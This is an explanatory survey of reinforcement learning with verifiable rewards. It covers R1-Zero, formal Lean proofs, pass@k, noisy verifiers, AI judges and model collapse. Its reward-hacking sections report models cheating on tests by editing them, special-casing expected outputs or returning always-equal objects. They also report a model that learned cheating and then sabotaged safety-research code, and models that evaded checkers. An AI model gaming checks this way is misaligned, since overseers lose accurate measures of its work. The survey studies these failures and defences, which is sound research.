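The clearest early demonstration of RLVR was R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it directly from a base model, a network that has had only its initial training on text. They gave it no worked solutions. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

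On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches, though it was not directly rewarded for this.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither part of the reward penalised these problems. R1-Zero was also poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore began training R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Some were R1-Zero's own outputs, which human annotators had filtered and corrected, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out. Later stages added a reward for keeping to one language, a large set of examples on other subjects, and reward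 models for helpfulness and safety.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Readable examples added | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| More RLVR | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| More examples, on reasoning and other subjects | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1, after training on mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

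Training on the first readable examples greatly improved instruction following but lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. RLVR then recovered most of those points and barely changed the other two scores. Keeping to one language slightly reduced accuracy, but DeepSeek accepted this because people prefer to read text in a single language.

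Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. Their results support this for the reasoning itself, but people still supplied the text the base model was trained on and the answers and tests the verifier used.

### Theorems that a program invented

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, was trained without human-written problems or solutions. A program drew random geometric figures and applied the rules of deduction until it had found everything that followed from them. For each fact it found, it traced back through the deductions to find which parts of the figure the proof needed. Each theorem therefore came with its proof, as a rendered image comes with its depth map. The program produced about 100 million of these theorems and proofs.

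The most valuable examples contained an extra construction, such as a line that the theorem doesn't mention. For instance, one can prove that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by drawing a line from the top corner to the middle of the base. Deduction rules alone don't produce such constructions. DeepMind trained a language model on the generated proofs to propose them, and the deduction program checked whether they completed the proof. Together, the two programs solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. The approach suits geometry because a short list of rules can generate an endless supply of interesting facts, whereas in most of mathematics random deductions are valid but uninteresting.

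### Formal proofs in late 2026

AI can now prove far harder theorems. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote the whole result in Lean (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). In October, it released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In response, seven Lean experts wrote that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026).

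On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

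Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate set of checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and an independent checker found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result depends. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, with help from AI. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen steps of the argument without proof. So mathematicians knew the proof was correct well before they could explain why it works.

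A checker can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes that AI models became very good in 2026 at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit a flaw instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen a model do this unprompted, but he responded by building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

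### The step that stays with people

None of these checkers can establish that the theorem in the code is the one that people had in mind. The blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. It states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as

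$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean, however, $\mathbb{N}$ includes zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it but would accept a disproof, and a careless reader might then report that AI had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. A theorem's name doesn't guarantee its content either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis.

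In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that it had passed would have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked the main result.

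This step was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it before the proof existed. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement.

Other theorems depend on definitions that no one has checked so carefully. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. In mid-November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable evidence but weaker than a proof, and stronger assurance requires someone who knows what a simple group is to read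 the definitions.

### Does the training add ability?

After RLVR, a model solves more problems at the first attempt. It may have learned to solve problems that it could not solve before, or it may only have become more reliable at ones that it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

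$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A. Average pass@256 therefore falls from over 99% to 50%.

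Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, RLVR models did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that RLVR helps models find existing solutions more efficiently but does not add new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can.

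Chen and colleagues reply that pass@k can fall even when a model has learned something new. The slope of pass@k with respect to $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is almost zero when $k$ is 256 and $p$ is more than a few per cent. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore already scores close to 1, and further training on it can barely raise the score. That training can still make the model's answers less varied, which can lose solutions to other problems.

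During training, some individual problems became solvable even though the base model had failed all 256 attempts at them. These gains did not show in the average because a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The 256 failures are weaker evidence than they seem that the base model could not solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 more than three-quarters of the time.

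Their experiments are more convincing. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model would have learned nothing from these problems under the group-relative rule, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely and other approaches more likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Based on this result, they developed a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems and skips those the model already solves often.

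| | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the last column represents 16, 14 and 19 solved problems. On two other benchmarks, the new method only matched the base model at 256 attempts.

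Studies differ on how much training changes what happens inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two results are compatible, since a model could develop some new reasoning features while its representation of arithmetic errors stays the same.

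Ordinary RLVR on small models seems mostly to improve reliability, with some real gains and some losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the problems most at risk are those a model solves only occasionally, which are the ones where making many attempts and checking them helps.

The implications for the largest models are less clear. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot have been in anyone's training data, so those models can solve new problems. But they combine several kinds of training with long searches and, in this case, a mathematician's guidance, so the proof doesn't show what RLVR contributed.

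### Rewards assigned at random

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that models from two other families improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

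Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had the ability. The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that clipping affects likely and unlikely outputs differently, so that even random rewards strengthen the model's existing habits, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of those in MATH-500 word for word, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation, arguing that the training leads the model to retrieve stored answers. The third is that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that strong models improve under random rewards whatever model family they belong to.

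Some of the apparent gain from RLVR probably also comes from better presentation of answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to how the prompt is worded, including whether it asks for a boxed answer. Chen and colleagues found that the base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer in any box.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this odd effect as a diagnostic tool. In its experiments, versions of a model from successive points in its initial training were given either correct or random rewards. Early versions barely improved with either kind. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and from the middle of training some also reached high accuracy with random ones. Comparing the results for the two kinds of reward shows how much the model gained from information about which answers were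 right. The comparison means little unless the test problems are newer than the model.

### Extending the method to free-form answers

In chemistry, law or medicine, a correct answer can take many forms, and a program that matches text will reject most of them. One solution is to have a language model compare the answer with a reference answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to do this and used its confidence as the reward. A model of the same size, trained with these rewards, beat the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 by 8.6 percentage points. Su and colleagues justify the approach by noting that strong language models usually agree with people about whether an answer is correct when the models are given a reference answer.

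Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, removed the verifier. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$, and the training program then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ in place of the model's own. The reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer:

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z).$$

Suppose the right answer is 6 apples. Sound reasoning might make "6" 80% likely, for a reward of 0.8. Reasoning that ends with 7 apples might make "6" only 2% likely, for a reward of 0.02. If there is only one correct answer, rewarding its probability gives the same result on average as checking sampled answers, but with less random variation.

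On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, VeriFree raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a verifier raised it to 65.9%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored the same. But Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens, so these results are little evidence of how well VeriFree works for long answers.

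Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed JEPO for longer answers, such as written proofs. Its reward is the logarithm of the reference answer's probability. They report that JEPO is as effective as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers and more effective on proofs, because RLVR has to leave out every problem whose answer it cannot check. Zhou and colleagues, however, read the same work as showing that such methods consistently fall behind training with a verifier. They suggest that JEPO also trains the model to produce the reference answer however poor its reasoning was. In the apple example, the model would learn to write "6" straight after concluding that there are 7.

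All three methods remove the need for an exact checker, but they still need a reference answer for every training question. Su and colleagues took their answers from experts, web users and other language models, and Zhou and colleagues collected about 61,000 questions with answers from the web.

A reference answer also helps only when good answers resemble each other. If the reference were a letter of condolence, VeriFree would give almost no reward to an equally kind letter in different words. Some teams therefore have an AI model grade answers against a rubric instead, so the reward is only as good as that model's judgement.

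## When the automatic check rewards the wrong thing

Engineers use tests to judge whether a program works, but the tests run it on only a few inputs, and users will run it on many others. A program that passes the tests usually works, but one that just looks up the expected outputs in a table also passes and is useless for any other input. Earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

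Training reinforces whatever passes the check, and the model makes a great many attempts. Even if only one attempt in ten thousand exploits a flaw in the check by accident, exploiting that flaw can become the model's standard approach.

### Three kinds of fault

A check can accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a mathematics checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Software tests often accept wrong code because they cover only some cases. In one audit, an automated attacker looked for patches (changes to a program) that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems.

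A check can also reject correct answers, which is the usual fault of programs that match text. Of 226,000 responses that such checkers rejected, 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct ones differed from the stored answer only in language, formatting or notation.

Finally, a check can leave out something that people require. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that they would have refused about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of these patches did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had accepted a wrong answer. Others broke unrelated code, were needlessly long or ignored the project's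 conventions.

The models, from 2024 and 2025, had only one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality. But training a model on those tests alone would not encourage it to write readable code, because the reward would be the same whether or not the code was readable.

### Why hard tasks are the most exposed

Suppose a check passes every correct attempt and also 2% of the wrong ones. If a share $c$ of attempts is correct and the check passes a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

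$$\frac{f(1-c)}{c + f(1-c)}.$$

The table gives the results for 100,000 attempts with $f = 2\%$.

| Correct attempts | Rewarded and right | Rewarded and wrong | Wrong share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,900 | 28% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,980 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,998 | 95% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. On easy tasks its mistakes hardly matter, but on the hardest ones nearly all the rewards go to wrong answers. Group-relative training makes this worse because it gives rare successes the most weight. When the model solves a task only once in a thousand attempts, a lone success in a group is probably a wrong answer that passed the check.

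### How much error training tolerates

Even so, the model may learn the right thing. In the last row, every correct attempt earns a reward, but a wrong attempt earns one only 2% of the time. If the check's mistakes are random, no particular wrong approach passes often enough for the model to learn it instead of the right one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out mathematically. Let $a$ be the share of right attempts that the check accepts, and let $J = a - f$. In their simplified model of training, the share $p$ of wrong answers changes at the rate

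$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. In the last row of the table $J$ is 0.98, so the theory predicts learning. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up.

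In *Checking the Checkers*, experiments with a small model on Python problems confirmed the turning point at $J = 0$. But a real training run has to end, so slower learning means a lower final score. The model scored 20.8 with a perfect check. With $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate many wrong test results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. When they reversed the results for a whole group of attempts 20% of the time, the final score stayed within one point of the 89 the model reached with correct results. The loss was about two points at 30% and large at 40%. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage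 in it, so with probability $p$ of a reversal, the average update to the model is $1 - 2p$ times the correct one. At 30%, it is 0.4 times as strong but still in the right direction.

The model was more sensitive to errors in individual attempts. Reversing the reward for 10% of attempts reduced its best score from 90.0 to 86.4. The margins of error are also fairly wide, and when the rewards for 20% of groups were reversed, they include a loss of up to 2.9 points.

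All these errors were random, but a real checker tends to make the same mistake every time. Suppose the 1,998 wrong but rewarded attempts in the table all used one trick, such as looking up the expected outputs. The trick would pass as reliably as a real solution and be twenty times as common. The value of $J$ would no longer be reassuring, because the model could raise its reward by using the trick more.

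In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately adding faults to a perfect checker. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, one model reached 85.6% accuracy.

| Planted fault | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final accuracy |
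| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

When the checker wrongly rejected answers, the models learned to get around it. One model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected English, and another repeated words to confuse the language detector. Wrong acceptances did lasting damage, but how much depended on what else the model did when it used the rewarded word. When "Certainly" earned the reward, the model put the word at the start and then mostly calculated as before. When "python" earned it, the model wrote computer code that it could not run and made up the result.

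The checker's error rate before training was a poor guide to final accuracy. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. After about 50 steps, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and accuracy levelled off. When the researchers halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above or below the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but final accuracy was lower. The task was simple and the faults were artificial, so results with real checkers may be less clear-cut.

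Wrong reference answers are another repeatable error. In earlier research, models trained with supposedly incorrect answers had improved almost as much as those trained with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, read 20 of those "incorrect" answers and found that 8 were right. They then cleaned the full set using AI models and manual checks, which removed 16.4% of it. A model trained on the remaining, truly wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

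They also tested the effect of labelling mistakes that people had made, using a task that involved translating questions into database queries. In a sample of 600 training examples, 62% of the labels needed correcting. Models trained on the original labels were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier claims of robustness invalid, but their results don't contradict the experiments with random errors. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, the check rejects every correct attempt and accepts every attempt that makes the same mistake. For that question $J$ is negative, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training will make the model worse. *Checking the Checkers* counts 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to other models.

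### What people found when they read the tests

The best evidence about real checks comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the problem description and the code, and the benchmark runs the tests that came with the original fix. The developers wrote those tests to check their own solution rather than other possible solutions.

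For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three people reading each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. One test required a warning whose exact wording the original developers had settled in a discussion the model could not see. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems. It was deliberately strict, since one reader's objection was enough to remove a problem. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

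The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the remaining problems were flawed. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names.

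The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out 362 problems. OpenAI also found that models from three companies had memorised some of the problems or their solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

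OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The best models had nevertheless passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions. Some models had also passed by copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

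### How often recent models cheat

On an ordinary task, a clever solution is hard to tell from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests to contradict the task description, so that a model can pass only by cheating. If a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. The models could see and edit the tests, but they were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and report any errors.

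On tasks based on SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong. It cheated only 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems with the same kind of error. When the SWE-bench tasks included both a correct test and one that contradicted it, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

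Newer models still cheat, but less often. *Reward Hacking*, a page in a web summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% of the time when told not to cheat. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively.

A model given an impossible task can only cheat or fail, so these rates are probably much higher than in everyday work. On tasks that models could solve honestly, *Checking the Checkers* reports cheating rates between 0% and 22.3% for 13 leading models.

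### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks whose checks they knew could be cheated. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that no check had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although the cheating continued. The researchers had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the experiment does not measure how often other misbehaviour follows in ordinary training.

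Cheating can also pass from one model to another. In a study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, researchers trained six models on another model's worked solutions, of which only 1.2% involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Removing the cheating examples before training prevented this, but it required a more reliable check than the one those examples had passed.

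### What the remedies achieve

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks, where the tests had helped them find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not edit them avoided most of this loss, but stopped only the cheating that relied on editing.

Instructions greatly reduced cheating by some models. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, the option to hand a faulty task to a person reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. That option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

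Hidden tests are less of a safeguard during training, because a model can learn what a check rewards without seeing the check. Egashira and colleagues never told their models about the magic words, but the models used them more and more because answers that contained them earned rewards.

A second, independent check can help more. If two checks each pass 2% of wrong attempts and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.04% of wrong attempts pass both. On a task where 0.1% of attempts are correct, the share of rewards that go to wrong attempts then falls from 95% to 29%. But if both checks make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. This is a serious problem with AI judges, since one study found that nine of them together were worth only about two independent votes.

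Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty check with a perfect one only at regular intervals. Using the perfect check on every tenth step prevented most of the damage in the cases where accuracy had levelled off. With the "python" fault, training still collapsed unless they used it on every second step.

People can also review a sample of what the check accepts and fix the faults they find. Zhu and Kang could tell from twenty examples that something was wrong with the earlier data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that closing known loopholes in one set of tasks cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. AI monitors can do some of the reviewing. On ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

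### Will better checks solve the problem?

Some of these faults are bugs that engineers can fix. Repairs can be very cheap once someone has found the fault. In one case, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for a total of $3.60. Where mathematicians have agreed on a formal statement, a proof checker leaves very little room for cheating.

But someone has to notice the fault first, and the training reward doesn't reveal it, because the reward rises whether the model is solving problems or exploiting the check. SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired version of an earlier benchmark, and three people had read each problem in it. OpenAI found the remaining faults only when it investigated why a strong model kept failing.

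AI models are making this search easier. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, a pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers marked 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. These faults matter most in training because they let wrong answers through. Having a model write the missing tests is not yet a reliable fix. In one study, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the correct solution.

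A better check also cannot settle requirements that people disagree about. METR's maintainers reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, without knowing where the patches came from, and approved only 68% of them. More tests can catch code that breaks other code, but they cannot determine whether a patch is readable enough when a project's maintainers disagree.

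## Labels made by AI models: self-training and AI judges

Language models can judge qualities that a test suite can't measure, such as whether code is readable. They can also write example replies, pick the better of two summaries or mark an essay. This makes them the most flexible source of automatic labels, and one of the cheapest. But their labels can draw only on what the models have already learned and what is in the prompt. The limits are easiest to see in the extreme case where a model trains on data it generated itself, with no other input.

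### Why a closed loop gains nothing

Let $X$ be the task as it really is and $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds of training. In each round, the model generates a dataset $D_t$, and training on it produces the next model. Li and colleagues describe this as a chain:

$$X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$$

Everything that $D_t$ contains about the task came through $Z_t$. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, no step in such a chain can add information about its source, so

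$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t).$$

Here $I(X; Z)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the model contains about the task.

If a question has four equally likely answers, A to D, finding the right one takes two bits of information. A model that has ruled out C and D has one of those bits. Even if it writes a million answers, half of them A and half B, a new model trained on these answers can learn from them only that the answer is A or B.

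An outside signal $S$ raises the limit:

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

The extra term measures only the information in $S$ that the model doesn't already have. A checker that rejects A supplies the missing bit, while one that rejects C adds nothing because the model had already ruled out C.

The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues had a judge model infer from a conversation what the user wanted, such as a concise reply, and decide whether replies complied. They then trained the judge repeatedly on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable, so nobody reading them would have noticed the drift.

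The inequality limits information, but performance also depends on how well a model uses the information it has. A model can contain information that it rarely uses, and some forms of self-training work because they help the model use it better, without adding any.

### A bell curve that narrows

In practice, a closed loop usually loses information, because each model learns from a finite sample. A Gaussian, or bell curve, shows how. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 numbers, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and so on. The usual fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is slightly too low, because the sample's mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. On average,

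$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{t+1}\right] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_t\right].$$

The expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate. The expected variance then stays constant, as *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) notes, but the expected standard deviation still shrinks. After 100 generations, about half of all runs have a variance below 0.36, and a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) proves that with this corrected estimate and a fixed sample size, the variance eventually goes to zero with probability 1. Larger samples slow the decline, but according to *Context Collapse* (2026), they prevent it only if the sample size grows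 faster than linearly across generations.

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand is in a certain dialect, a sample of 100 sentences misses it about 90% of the time. A model that copied the frequencies in a sample without the dialect would never produce it, and neither would later models trained only on that model's output. Shumailov and colleagues call the whole process model collapse. In its early stage the model loses rare cases, and in its late stage the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data.

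### Collapse in language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and used these continuations to fine-tune the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, did worse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

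When each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. Even without those articles, the loss was limited. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in an earlier version of the experiment, perplexity rose, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Generating text by searching for highly probable continuations, instead of sampling at random, may also have reduced its variety.

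In most collapse experiments, each generation's data replaces the previous data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the new data to everything collected so far. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. Part of the advantage could have come from having more data, so they also tried replacing everything with a larger synthetic set each time. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

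They explain the difference with a simpler problem, fitting a straight-line relationship to $T$ noisy data points per generation. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the relationship has $d$ inputs, the expected error after $n$ generations is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times n \;\;\text{(replacing)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\;\text{(accumulating)}.$$

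Every generation adds its full noise when new data replaces the old. When data accumulates instead, the $i$-th generation's data is only $1/i$ of the total, so it adds only $1/i^2$ times the first generation's squared error, and the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times that first error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Generation | Replacing | Replacing with an ever larger synthetic set | Accumulating |
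|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

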